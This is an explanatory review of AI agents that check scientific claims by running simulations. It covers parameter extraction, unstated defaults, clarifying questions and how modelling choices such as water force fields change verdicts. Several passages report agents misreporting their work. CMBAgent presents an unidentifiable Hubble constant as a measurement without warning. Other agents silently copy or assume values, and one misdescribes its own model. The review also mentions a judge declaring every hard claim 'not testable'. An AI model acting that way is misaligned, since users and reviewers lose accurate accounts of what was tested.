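*SimulRAG* checks a language model's own answers with a fixed simulator for each subject. It uses the simulator SUMO for traffic, and emulators, which are machine-learning models trained to imitate slower simulators, for climate and influenza.

One question is how severe an influenza season will be in four American states if it begins around 7 October, each infected person initially infects 2.2 others, the seasons have a moderate effect and 10 percent of people are already immune. After the language model has written five answers, the system gives it the question and the simulator's handbook, and the model fills in the simulator's parameters. A program rejects parameter names that aren't in the handbook and values outside the permitted range, and prompts the model to try again. It would not catch a wrong value within the permitted range. In 600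 trial calls, the program rejected the model's parameters 30 times, usually because of a wrong name.

The system takes the parameters from the question, not from each claim, so a claim about different conditions, such as that the peak would come later if more people were immune, might need a run that the system never makes. GPT-4o reads the handbook to decide which claims are within the simulator's scope. It excluded 34.5 percent of the climate claims, 41 percent of the influenza claims and 50.4 percent of the traffic claims, and human reviewers confirmed most of these exclusions. An AI judge needs the same scope check before it can return a verdict of "not testable".

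The final answers contained 30.4 percent more distinct true claims than the strongest alternative's, and the share of claims that were true was 16.3 percent higher. In a review of about 21,000 claims, the researchers found about 165 explicit errors. About 70 percent of the errors came from misreading the simulator's output, 25 percent from misjudging whether the simulator could test the claim, and 5 percent from choosing the wrong parameters.

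The parameter errors are rare partly because of how the researchers wrote the questions. They picked values for the simulator's inputs, ran it, and had a language model turn the inputs and results into a question and a reference answer. The influenza question therefore contains nearly everything the simulator needs, which leaves the system's model little to interpret. The reference answers come from the same simulators the system uses, and the system's model is instructed to assume that the simulator's results are completely correct. The gains show that the system can make an answer agree with a simulator, but they aren't evidence that the simulator is right about influenza.

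### Copying parameters out of papers

SimAgents reads a cosmology paper and writes the input files for the simulation the paper describes, but it doesn't judge the paper's claims. One agent reads the paper, another reads the software manual, and they correct each other's work. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested it on 41 published simulations of how matter in the universe clumps into galaxies and larger structures.

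With GPT-4, SimAgents had an F1 score of 98.67 percent, which combines the share of extracted parameters that are correct with the share of required parameters that are found. A single agent with both documents scored 93.64 percent. Because an input file contains many parameters, even SimAgents made an average of 0.46 errors in parameter values per simulation. If these errors were spread randomly across files, more than a third of the files would contain at least one.

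These errors can be large. A paper may give the size of the simulated box as 100 in units based on megaparsecs, while the software expects kiloparsecs. If the agent copies the 100, the simulation still runs, but the box is a thousand times too small in each direction, and matter forms very different structures. The system also invented parameter names about 0.3 times per simulation, but these are easier to catch because they don't appear in the manual.

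The researchers ran the simulations that would finish within a few days and inspected their output. For the rest, some of which would have taken months, they only compared the settings with the paper. Comparing settings is a reasonable test of copying, but it can't show whether a setting the paper never mentioned would have changed the result. AutoMat's agents had to supply such settings themselves, which may be one reason they did so much worse with papers than SimAgents did with an older model.

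### Judging claims that may be false

Unlike AutoMat, two benchmarks include false claims, but most of the systems tested on them don't run anything. One is SFBench, a set of 197 claims from the SciFy programme, spread roughly evenly across its feasibility scale. Costello and colleagues report baseline results for o1, o3 and GPT-5, which answered from memory, without web search or simulation. The newer models agreed more with the experts, but all three agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Each model was very consistent across three runs.

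When a claim leaves out a temperature or a pressure, SFBench prompts the model to judge the claim under each plausible value and combine the judgments into one score, weighted by how likely each value is. A model that only reasons can do this in a paragraph, but a judge that runs simulations would need a separate run for each value.

In *Matter-of-Fact*, Jansen, Hassan and Wang (2025) built a larger set of 8,400 claims about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read recent papers and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false. A judge may use only information from before the source paper appeared. The best baseline, Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 20 worked examples, was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Every baseline scored 8 to 19 percentage points lower on claims with numbers than on qualitative ones.

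In one of the Matter-of-Fact baselines, the model wrote a small experiment or simulation in Python, ran it, and used the output to judge the claim.

| | What the system starts from | Does it run a simulation? | Are some claims false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMat | Claims from papers | For many claims; others need machine learning or analysis of existing output | Experts believed none were |
| CompMat-Bench | Described research steps | In most workflows; single tasks use precomputed results for expensive simulations | It doesn't test verdicts on claims |
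| SimulRAG | A model's own answers | Yes, mainly with emulators | Yes, where the model is wrong |
| SimAgents | Descriptions of simulations | Yes, except the largest | It doesn't judge claims |
| Matter-of-Fact | Claims based on papers | Only in the code baseline, and not for every claim | Half |
| SFBench | Claims written by experts | Not in the published baselines | Many are infeasible |

The code baseline therefore provides rare evidence of how often models confirm other people's false claims when they choose their own tests. Given the same worked examples, Sonnet 3.7 accepted 50 percent of the false claims with code and 44 percent without it. GPT-4o-mini accepted 34 percent with code and 25 percent without it, while o4-mini accepted 29 percent with code and 30 percent without it. Code lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy fell the most, from 72 to 63 percent,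 and the share of true claims it rejected rose from 13 to 25 percent.

These models are old, and to keep costs down, Jansen and colleagues allowed each program only ten minutes and a single attempt, with no chance to fix a bug. Few serious simulations of a battery or an alloy would fit within those limits, so a model would often have had to test something simpler than the claim. A current agent with days of computing time would probably write much better tests. But the results show that a model can become less accurate when it is given the output of a test it designed.

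## What happens to the choices that a claim leaves open?

The agents that tested published claims did worst when they had to work out the method from the paper, partly because papers leave out settings that specialists take for granted. Leaving them out is reasonable, because a claim that included everything a simulator needs would be about as long as the input file.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* sorts the values in a simulation of underground rock by how easily a reader could fill them in. Some are software defaults, such as the output format, or standard numerical settings, such as error tolerances. Others are physical values that a specialist could infer, such as the density of a fluid. The rest define the problem, including its geometry, loads and duration. The researchers cut eight detailed descriptions down to these problem-defining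 values, which shortened the text by half. A claim usually lacks many of the problem-defining values too, as the one about the cooling pin did.

Experts don't all fill such gaps in the same way. *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* (Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues, 2025) compared simulations of the same underground carbon dioxide stores by 18 groups from research institutions and industry. To leave little room for interpretation, the organisers had tested drafts of the problem on four likely participants, shared sample input files and held workshops to resolve ambiguities. Several reported quantities still commonly differed by a factor of two to three.

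The choice of simulator generally mattered no more than which group did the work, and unreported choices mattered at least as much as reported ones. Nordbotten and colleagues inferred this partly by elimination, from differences that remained among groups using the same grid, so numerical settings may explain some of the spread. Mistakes may explain some too, since the groups updated or corrected 80 percent of the data after the deadline.

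### Building a reservoir model by asking questions

Lie and colleagues, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the university NTNU, designed the agent JutulGPT to bring open choices to the user's attention. It loops through three phases, called interpret, act and validate. The agent first reads the request and looks for missing details. For each one, it either asks the user or picks a value and logs the assumption. It then searches the simulator's documentation and examples, writes the code and checks it for obvious errors. Finally, it runs the code and uses any error messages to revise its work. The loop ends when the simulation finishes and the agent detects no remaining ambiguity.

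The main test was an oil reservoir. The user asked for a block of rock 1,000 metres square and 50 metres thick, with three layers of different permeability, bent into a dome. Four wells at the corners would inject water and three wells inside would produce oil. The water injected over ten years had to equal the total volume of the rock's pores. The user didn't specify the rock's porosity, the fluids' viscosities and densities, or the dome's height. The user told the agent to consult them on important decisions and to state all its assumptions.

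The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, asked about these points before writing any code and proposed a default for each with a short physical justification. For example, it suggested a constant porosity, but the user preferred one that varied randomly from place to place. Several runs then failed, mainly because the agent had called the simulator's functions incorrectly. After repairs, the full ten-year simulation finished on a grid of 300,000 cells and injected the right amount of water.

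These were favourable conditions for asking questions, because the user was available, knew the subject and had no stake in the result.

### Three attempts to rebuild the reservoir

Lie and colleagues next had the agent describe its finished model in three texts. The first, a reproduction prompt, gave the most operational detail. It was meant to recreate the simulation exactly and included formulas for the shape of the rock and the seed for the random numbers. The second was a technical report with equations and parameter values but no instructions for a particular simulator. The third was a single paragraph in the style of a journal article.

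Three new agents each received one of these texts and had to rebuild the model without asking anyone questions or seeing the original code or its results. All three simulations ran and looked physically plausible, but they all differed from the original.

| Starting text | What differed from the original |
|---|---|
| Reproduction prompt | The permeability and porosity of individual cells |
| Technical report | The same, plus fluids that don't compress and a different choice of solver |
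| Journal-style paragraph | All of the above, plus the positions of the producing wells, the shape of the dome and layers, and the total pore volume |

The reproduction prompt included the random seed, so the new agent drew the same sequence of random numbers. But the original code drew all the permeabilities for a layer and then all its porosities, while the new code alternated between the two, cell by cell, so the numbers ended up in different places. Each cell's value was independent of its neighbours', so the differences tended to average out and the overall flow changed little. In rock with long connected channels, the change in order could have altered where the water went.

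Compressibility had a much larger effect. The model's fluid densities were given for surface pressure, but reservoir pressure was almost 90 times higher. In the original simulation, the oil compressed more than the water, which brought their densities closer together. The water had less tendency to sink, and it advanced in a patchy, mixed pattern. In the version rebuilt from the technical report, neither fluid compressed, and the water sank quickly and ran along the bottom layer, which was also the most permeable. A judge testing the claim that injected water would sweep all three layers could have reached opposite verdicts from the two simulations.

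The agent with only the journal-style paragraph had to invent more. It placed the producing wells symmetrically, which changed how much each would produce, and used different formulas for the dome and the layers. The resulting shape had a different pore volume, so the reservoir started with a different amount of fluid and received a different amount of water.

This agent also made the fluids incompressible, following the paragraph's statement that the densities are constant. Lie and colleagues instead treat incompressibility as one permissible reading of the paragraph. The mistake was in the description written by the agent that had built the original model.

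### Defaults that never reach the log

The first agent could misdescribe its own model because it had never decided whether the fluid should be compressible. Its code relied on the simulator's default, which was a compressible fluid. As Lie and colleagues put it, "A choice that was never made cannot appear in an assumption log". The agent wrote the technical report from the same incomplete account of its model, so the report also omitted the density–pressure relationship. The user's instruction to state all assumptions didn't help, because the agent hadn't identified compressibility as an assumption.

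A reviewer would also struggle to find such a default by reading the code. The original model had no line making the fluid compressible, whereas making it incompressible in the rebuilt model took two lines that anyone could spot and delete.

A better language model may not solve the problem of missing values by reading more carefully. In *Subsurface Model Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly identified the grid, the fluids and the connected bodies of sand from a raw reservoir input file, without any tools. But a language model can't read a value that isn't in the file. The agent has to know what the simulator will do when the value is absent, or look it up.

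Lie and colleagues suggest that the agent keep a checklist of everything a configuration leaves to defaults, and either log each item or ask the user to confirm it. Someone would have to compile that list for each simulator and keep it current. Some programs make this easier by printing the settings they used. VASP, for example, records in its main output file whether it treated a material as magnetic, even if the input file doesn't mention magnetism.

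Reading the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute. In an easier test, a user asked JutulGPT for two simulations of water pushing oil from one corner of a square to the opposite corner, one with favourable displacement and one with unfavourable. Displacement is favourable when the water is less mobile than the oil, for instance because it's more viscous, since it then pushes the oil ahead of it fairly evenly. It's unfavourable when the water is thin and the oil is thick, because the water tends to slip past the oil. While planning, the agent got this backwards and wrote that thin water displacing thick oil was the favourable case.

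The agent's code had the relationship the right way round. By default, it made the water five times as viscous as the oil, which gives a favourable displacement, though Lie and colleagues don't print the lines that set the viscosities for each of the two runs. The agent's later explanation of the physics was also correct. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning would have reported an error that the code didn't contain. Sound reasoning could just as easily accompany a wrong file, so a log of reasoning is weak evidence of what the simulator ran.

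### What a judge can do about an open choice

A judge that notices an open choice has four options.

| Option | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use a default and record it | One run | The default suits a different situation from the claim's |
| Ask the claimant | A delay and some of the claimant's time | The claimant is out of reach, doesn't know, or picks whichever answer helps |
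| Test several readings | More runs for every open choice | The readings give different verdicts, or all share an overlooked default |
| Return "not testable" | The user gets no verdict | The judge uses it to avoid difficult claims |

The best option depends mainly on whether the choice can change the verdict. In the cooling-pin test, any default wall temperature was safe because the temperature cancelled out of the ratio. But the heat-transfer coefficient *h* could change the verdict. The judge assumed a value of 10, and with an insulated tip, the ratio falls below the pass mark of 1.8 once *h* rises just above 12. Even confirmation from the claimant that the pin was in still air wouldn't have settled the verdict, because 10 was only a plausible value for still air.

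The advantage of asking the claimant is that they know what they meant, which no simulation can reveal. But a claimant with a stake in the verdict may not answer honestly. If a claim leaves four choices open, with two defensible settings for each, there are 16 possible specifications. If the judge asks after the results are in, the claimant needs only one of these to pass and can say it was the one they meant. For example, a manufacturer whose pin failed in water could say that it had meant still air.

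The judge can make it harder for a claimant to pick the most favorable specification by asking about the open choices before it runs anything and recording the answers. This works less well if the claimant has the same simulator, because they can try all 16 specifications in advance and answer accordingly, so the judge should attach the answers to the verdict. If the manufacturer chooses still air, the simulation may support the claim that doubling the length nearly doubles the heat in still air, but not the original sentence as read by a customer who would take it to cover pumped water.

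Testing all 16 readings removes the need to trust the claimant, but it can take a lot of computation. Sixteen versions of Paimon's lithium calculation, for example, would take about 192 hours of graphics-processor time. If the verdict is the same for every reading, the ambiguity doesn't matter. Otherwise, the judge can at least report which choice the verdict depends on. But the extra runs can't expose a default that nobody noticed. If JutulGPT had varied the porosity and the viscosities 16 ways, every run could still have had the same compressible fluids.

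"Not testable" is the right answer when the simulator can't represent what the claim is about, or when the verdict depends on a choice that nobody can settle. But a judge that gives this answer for every difficult claim will make few mistakes and be of little use. Claimants also have a reason to write vaguely if vagueness protects their claims from refutation. The judge can weaken that incentive by listing what the claimant would have to specify to make the claim testable.

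### Do agents notice what is missing?

All four options require the judge to notice that a choice is open. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, groups their responses to vague queries by whether the agent asks a question, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having noticed the vagueness. The treatment of compressibility in the JutulGPT experiment belongs in the last group.

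In a talk titled *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat (2026) reported that the astrophysics agent CMBAgent never volunteered known problems with its results. The paper of the same name, by Rawat and Flek (2026), describes the tests. In one, CMBAgent had to fit supernova data with two free parameters, including the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding. These data alone can't determine the Hubble constant. A supernova may look faint because it's far away or because it gives off less light, and separating the two requires an independent measurement of distance.

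Four of the five trials finished, and the agent presented a Hubble constant as a measurement. According to Rawat and Flek, the result only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent allowed. They also fault the agent for adding this parameter without authorisation, but the prompt they print includes a request for it. The agent's failure was that it didn't object. A judge in the same position should return "not testable" for any claim about the Hubble constant but still give a verdict on dark energy, whose share of the universe the agent estimated accurately.

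In a second test, the agent estimated the mass of the dark matter halo around a galaxy. A heavier, more diffuse halo can fit the data about as well as a lighter, denser one. Five trials gave masses from 10 billion to about 8 trillion times that of the Sun, and the agent didn't warn in any of them that its estimate was unreliable. The study covers one agent and a handful of deliberately difficult problems, so it can't show how common this behaviour is.

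In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on a much larger set of problems in computational science. They removed details from 570 complete problems and planted contradictions in another 572. The models were told to look for both. Before writing a final specification, the models could question a simulated user, one question at a time. This user was another language model that answered only from the original problem.

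GPT-5.2 was the best of the five models at recovering missing details. It asked about everything that was missing and wrote a correct specification in about 72 percent of cases involving differential equations, but in fewer than 30 percent of those in fluid mechanics. Across the five models, questions led to a correct answer for only 24 to 54 percent of the missing details about the governing physics, which are the choices most likely to change what is being tested.

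The models also filled some gaps correctly without asking, in about 8 percent of cases with missing details and 15 percent of those with contradictions. In one case, the user wanted to know how an L-shaped structure would deform but hadn't mentioned that its inner edges carried no load. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about the direction of gravity and the layout of the grid, and both times the user told it to make a reasonable assumption. The model then specified unloaded inner edges without asking. The guess was right, but the user had no chance to correct it, and a reviewer couldn't tell it from something the user had requested.

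The exact rates are uncertain because a language model did the scoring. Across 80 cases, the model agreed with a human expert 71 percent of the time on whether the conversation had properly settled the case.

Agents ask even less when they can find a substitute for the answer. In the study of underground simulations, agents received the shortened descriptions and a tool for consulting a supervisor, played by another language model that had the full version. They used the tool in only 2 of 64 runs. Instead, they searched the simulator's example files and copied values from similar problems. The instructions encouraged agents to infer values where they could in half of the runs and were neutral in the other half, but the rate was the same in both.

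Copying a missing value from other examples works well for some values. In one task, the fluid's missing viscosity appeared in 210 other examples, but the stiffness of the rock appeared in none. A judge that copies a rock's stiffness from another example is using a default chosen for a different rock, and it may not treat this as an assumption.

*AM-Bench (2026)* suggests that agents respond differently depending on what is missing. When the goal of a task was unclear or absent, the completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents paused to ask. When a constraint was unclear or absent, completion fell by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 points. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since an agent can't follow a constraint it hasn't seen. A boundary condition is more like a constraint than a goal, so an agent that would stop if it had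 no claim to test may carry on without knowing what surrounds the cooling pin.

Newer models ask questions more often, but still infrequently. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operated a computer on behalf of simulated users who left some requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, where most of the omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. Across all models, only 24 percent of the questions were about something the user had omitted, while 53 percent were about something the user had already stated.

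About 9 percent of the simulated users' answers contradicted the task, and agents that received one scored about half as well as the others. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. A claimant could mislead a judge in the same way without intending to. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, also warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and bring irrelevant information into the agent's work.

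Training can improve an agent's decisions about when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked before answering on 86 percent of vague instructions, and it correctly judged whether a question was necessary on 84 percent of all instructions, vague and complete. These were general instructions, where the gap is usually in the wording. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks, argues that an agent should ask only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. To estimate that worth, a judge needs to know how much the answer would change the verdict, and finding out may take several simulations.

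## How far do defensible modelling choices change the verdict?

The agents that rebuilt the oil reservoir got different results partly because its description left some choices open. But a judge can notice every open choice, settle each one as a specialist would, and still reach the wrong verdict, because specialists disagree about some choices, often for good reasons. For example, the simulated freezing point of water depends on which water model the judge picks, even though water is one of the most simulated substances.

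### Does water freeze at −10 °C?

Suppose a judge is given the true claim that pure water at ordinary pressure eventually freezes at −10 °C. The judge could test it by using molecular dynamics to find the temperature at which simulated ice melts. If that temperature is above −10 °C, ice is the stable form at −10 °C and the simulation supports the claim.

One way to find the melting point is to put ice and liquid water side by side in the same simulated box and see which one grows. *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation* (2009) describes such a test with 870 molecules and a force field called TIP4P/2005. The ice melted completely at 252 kelvin and above, and the water froze completely at 242 kelvin. At 249 kelvin (−24 °C), the boundary between them didn't move for 10 nanoseconds, so that is the estimated melting point.

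TIP4P/2005 is one of a group of force fields that treat a water molecule as a rigid body with a few fixed electric charges. They differ mainly in where the charges are placed and in which properties of real water their designers tried to match. The next table gives melting points for six of them, calculated by comparing the free energies of ice and liquid water. The value for TIP3P comes from Vega, Abascal and colleagues (2009), in *What ice can teach us about water interactions*, and the others from *Determination of phase diagrams via computer simulation*.

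| Force field | Melting point of ice | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| TIP3P | 146 K (−127 °C) | Refuted |
| SPC/E | 215 K (−58 °C) | Refuted |
| TIP4P | 232 K (−41 °C) | Refuted |
| TIP4P/2005 | 252 K (−21 °C) | Refuted |
| TIP4P/Ice | 272 K (−1 °C) | Supported |
| TIP5P | 274 K (1 °C) | Supported |

Four of the six force fields refute a true claim, and numerical error can't explain this. Vega, Martin-Conde and Patrykiejew (2006), in *Absence of superheating for ice Ih with a free surface*, measured five melting points by a different method, exposing a block of ice to a vacuum and checking whether it melted. Their results agreed with the earlier ones, and they put the remaining uncertainty at 3 to 4 kelvin, whereas the force fields in the table differ by up to 128 kelvin. *How important is the dielectric constant in water modeling?* (2025) still puts the melting point of TIP4P/2005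 at about 250 kelvin.

A specialist could defend most of these choices. The designers of TIP3P, TIP4P and SPC/E fitted them to the density of liquid water at room temperature and the heat needed to evaporate it, and all three are popular for simulating liquids. The case for TIP4P/2005 is even stronger, because Vega and colleagues compared it with TIP3P, TIP4P and TIP5P on ten properties and concluded that it described almost all of them best. A judge looking for the best general-purpose model of water could reasonably choose TIP4P/2005 and would then get this claim wrong.

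TIP4P/Ice does better on melting because its designers gave up on matching the heat of evaporation. Some sacrifice like this seems unavoidable in simple models. Real water is densest 4 degrees above its melting point, but in models with three charges the gap is about 25 degrees, so no such model can match both temperatures. TIP5P melts at the right temperature, but its ice is about 7 percent too dense, and ordinary ice isn't the model's most stable crystal. In *Homogeneous ice nucleation evaluated for several water models* (2014), no model matched the density, melting temperature and heat of melting at once.

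Few specialists would choose the TIP3P water model to study ice, but it often comes bundled with force fields for biological molecules. A judge could therefore use it by default to test whether an antifreeze protein keeps water liquid at −10 °C. The simulated water would stay liquid with or without the protein.

The way the judge looks for freezing can also change the verdict. Real water can stay liquid below its freezing point for a long time, so a judge that cooled liquid water and waited might never see ice. Vega and colleagues report that simulated ice with no surface where melting can start usually survives to 80 or 90 degrees above its true melting point. A judge that used TIP4P and checked whether a solid block of ice lasted at −10 °C would find that it did, and would support the true claim for the wrong reason.

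One partial remedy is to measure temperatures relative to the model's melting point. In *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare models of liquid water at 25 degrees above each model's melting point, which they treat as its room temperature. A judge could do the same for a claim about how fast ice grows at −10 °C, by simulating ice 10 degrees below the model's melting point. But this method can't test whether water freezes at −10 °C, because it assumes that −10 °C is below the melting point.

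### Different programs, different functionals

DFT needs no force field, but the judge still has to choose a functional, which approximates how electrons affect one another. Li and colleagues calculated the melting point of ice with four functionals that researchers have used for water.

| Functional | Melting point of ice |
|---|---|
| revPBE0-D3 | 303 K (30 °C) |
| revPBE-D3 | 313 K (40 °C) |
| SCAN0 | 322 K (49 °C) |
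| SCAN | 330 K (57 °C) |

All four support the claim that water freezes at −10 °C. They would also support the false claim that it freezes at 25 °C, so their support for the true claim is weak evidence that they are accurate.

The verdict also depends on which machine-learning model the simulation uses. Melting takes too long to simulate directly with DFT, so researchers train a fast model to imitate DFT. Li and colleagues list four such models, made by different groups but all trained on the revPBE0-D3 functional. Their melting points are 246, 275, 290.5 and 296 kelvin when the simulation treats atomic nuclei as classical particles. The lowest (−27 °C) refutes the claim, and the other three support it. Li and colleagues compared two of the models closely and suspect that the difference comes from their training data. A judge that recorded only the functional in its specification would leave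 out a choice that can reverse the verdict.

The choice of DFT program matters much less. Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, in *Reproducibility in density functional theory calculations of solids*, tested 15 programs in 2016, using 40 variants of the method on crystals of 71 elements. Every calculation used the same functional, PBE. For each crystal, they calculated how the energy changes as the volume goes from 6 percent below its equilibrium value, V₀, to 6 percent above it. They then measured the typical gap between the energy curves from two methods, *a* and *b*, as

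Δ = √( ∫ (E_b − E_a)² dV / 0.12V₀ ).

For most recent methods, the average gap was about one thousandth of an electronvolt per atom. Two sets of high-quality laboratory measurements on copper, silver and gold differ by about as much. Older methods had larger gaps. One program's average gap from the most exact methods fell from 6.5 thousandths with atomic data from 1998 to 0.7 thousandths with data from 2015.

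This agreement is a kind of verification, so it doesn't show that PBE is right for a particular claim. *Error estimates for solid-state density-functional theory predictions* (2012) reports that PBE grossly overestimates the volumes of solid rare gases, such as frozen argon. A judge who tested a claim about solid argon with all 15 programs could get the same wrong answer from each.

The programs also agree only if the other settings match. *How to verify the precision of density-functional-theory implementations* (2023), a later set of reference calculations, tells users to keep the smearing at a fixed value, because in extreme cases another value can significantly change a crystal's volume. Smearing is a setting that blurs which energy levels the electrons occupy. The paper also tells users to leave out magnetism, so settings that exactly reproduce its result for iron would still be wrong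 for the superconducting-alloy claim.

Two different functionals therefore usually make a better test of a DFT verdict than two different programs, as the sodium battery material also suggests.

### When expert groups simulate the same problem

Molecular simulations don't agree as closely, even when they use the same force field. In *Round Robin Study*, Schappals, Mecklenfeld and colleagues (2017) gave 24 tasks to five German research groups, which used eight programs between them. Each task specified one of four simple liquids (ethane, propane and two forms of butane), a force field, and the temperatures and pressures to simulate. The groups worked separately to calculate the liquid's density and potential energy, and a coordinator gave them only qualitative feedback.

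Even with these simple liquids, the groups needed several rounds to remove gross errors. After that, most of the remaining differences were small enough for practical purposes, but often larger than the statistical errors the groups had calculated for their own results. Some were unacceptable. Two commercial programs gave such poor initial results that the organisers dropped them from the study.

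Many of the possible causes are mistakes of execution, such as bugs or runs that are too short. Schappals and colleagues estimate that a typical molecular simulation program of 100,000 lines contains hundreds or thousands of errors, though most don't affect any given result. Other causes are choices in the input file. For example, a program can ignore electrical forces between molecules beyond a certain distance or include them by a more elaborate method. According to Vega and colleagues, this choice moves the temperature at which the TIP5P model of water is densest from 277 to 285 kelvin.

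A judge shouldn't treat the error bar from a single program as the whole uncertainty. If a claim depended on a very small difference in density, two competent groups could reach opposite verdicts, each with an error bar that excluded the other's result.

Fluid flow has an extra source of disagreement, because most simulations of turbulent flow can't calculate every swirl and need a turbulence model to approximate the smaller ones. The FDA organised a test of such simulations using a simplified medical device, a tube with a narrow throat that suddenly widens. This shape can damage red blood cells at some flow rates. Twenty-eight groups simulated the flow at five rates, from smooth to turbulent, without seeing the measurements that three laboratories were making.

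The simulations differed considerably from one another and from the measurements. The turbulence models did not accurately predict speeds and stresses just after the widening, where the fluid circulates backwards. A judge testing a claim that a device is gentle on blood might need these stresses, and at most flow rates it would have had several defensible turbulence models to choose from.

Agreeing on a turbulence model wouldn't have removed all the spread. In another comparison, 19 teams simulated flow over a step in a channel that suddenly becomes five times wider, with no measurements or reference solution to guide them. Teams that chose the same turbulence model still got noticeably different results, and so did teams that used none. The organisers attributed this to the combined effect of the many other decisions each user makes.

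### Running more than one specification

Data analysts have a similar problem, because they can reasonably clean and model the same data in different ways. In 2016, the psychologist Sara Steegen and her colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which a researcher tries every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. Specification-curve analysis, developed by Uri Simonsohn, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, sorts those results from lowest to highest and shows which choices produced each one.

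A many-analyst study instead gives the same question and data to several independent teams. In a well-known example, 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. This approach takes more human effort, but it can reveal choices that a single analyst wouldn't have thought to vary. The comparisons of molecular and fluid-flow simulations revealed differences between groups in much the same way.

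AI agents make it easy to add analysts. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and each reached the result it was assigned.

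The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first agent estimated that depression scores are 0.0045 points lower for each additional unit of vitamin D. The second agent's estimate was close to zero, but its 95 percent interval, from −0.0050 to +0.0060, includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis couldn't rule out that effect. The experiment shows that an agent can reach the answer somebody wants through defensible choices, but not how much agents would disagree if they weren't aiming for a particular answer.

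Some modelling choices that change a result are easy to overlook. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate people playing a game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. Reformatting the description of a player's character, without changing its content, changed how often GPT-5.2 cooperated by 76 percentage points, but changed another model's rate by only 1 point. Few researchers would list the format of a description as an assumption, and testing only the second model would have made it seem harmless.

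A judge can adapt these methods to simulations. Before running anything, it lists the open modelling choices and the settings a specialist would accept for each. It then runs every sensible combination, or a random sample if there are too many, and reports what share supports the claim. It should also report which choice separates the supporting results from the refuting ones.

### The cooling pin's flip point

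The cooling-pin claim is a good place to try this, because each run takes only a line of arithmetic. With an insulated tip, the heat from a pin of length *L* is proportional to tanh(*mL*). Doubling the length gives tanh(2*mL*), and a standard identity turns the ratio of the two into

ratio = 2 / (1 + tanh²(*mL*)),

where *L* is the shorter length, 50 mm. The ratio is close to 2 when *mL* is small and falls towards 1 as it grows.

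With a pass mark of 1.8, the verdict flips when tanh²(*mL*) equals 2/1.8 − 1, or one ninth, so tanh(*mL*) is one third and *mL* is about 0.347. Since *m*² = 4*h*/*kD*, the heat-transfer coefficient *h* is then 12 watts per square metre per kelvin, using the earlier values of 200 for the conductivity *k* and 5 mm for the diameter *D*. This is well inside the plausible range for a pin in still air, which is about 4 to 29 judging from the MIT textbook's examples. With a pass mark of 1.6, the verdict flips when *h* is near 30, just beyond that range.

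Suppose the judge tries five values of *h* (5, 10, 15, 20 and 25), the textbook's two values for the conductivity of aluminium (165 and 205), and two treatments of the tip (insulated, or losing heat at the same rate as the sides). Combining these choices gives 20 specifications.

| Pass mark | Specifications that support the claim | Value of *h* where the verdict flips (*k* = 200, insulated tip) |
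|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| 1.8 | 6 of 20 | 12 |
| 1.9 | 1 of 20 | 5.5 |

The pass mark affects the verdict most, followed by *h*. Simulation can't settle the pass mark, because it depends on what "nearly doubles" means. At a pass mark of 1.8, every specification with *h* at 5 supports the claim, and every one with *h* at 15 or more refutes it. Conductivity determines the verdict only when *h* is 10. The treatment of the tip never changes the verdict at this pass mark, so a judge could ignore it.

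The judge could next ask the claimant what would count as nearly doubling, and somebody could measure *h* for a real pin. The judge can now report that the claim holds in still air if "nearly doubles" means at least 1.8 and *h* is below about 12, which is more useful to an engineer than the earlier report that the claim was supported with a ratio of 1.83.

### Why the share isn't a probability

The result "6 of 20" depends on which specifications the judge chose to include, so it doesn't mean the claim has a 30 percent chance of being true. If the judge had tried values of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 for *h*, which are also reasonable for still air, 15 of the 20 specifications, or 75 percent, would have supported the claim at a pass mark of 1.8, without any change in the physics. The flip point would have stayed the same, so it's the better number to report.

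Two thirds of the water models in the table contradict a true claim, so a majority vote would wrongly reject it. Adding more models fitted to room-temperature liquid water would probably only increase that majority.

The spread also means different things in the two cases. Cooling pins have different values of *h*, depending on their shape, temperature and surroundings, so the spread shows where the claim holds. But real water has one melting point at ordinary pressure, so when force fields give different values, most of them must be wrong, and the judge should check them against a known case to find out which. This is easy for water, but for a new alloy the judge may have to check the model on the most similar measured material and hope that the model is as accurate for the alloy.

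Unanimity also doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. Hydrogen nuclei are so light that they behave partly like waves, and Li and colleagues calculated how this affects the melting point of ice. In their models trained on the four functionals, the effect raised the melting point by 7 to 19 degrees. Experiments imply that it lowers the melting point, because ice made with heavier hydrogen, in which the effect is weaker, melts at a higher temperature. A judge that tested this with all four functionals would have found complete agreement on the wrong answer. Of their models, only the one trained on a different method, MB-pol, got the direction right.

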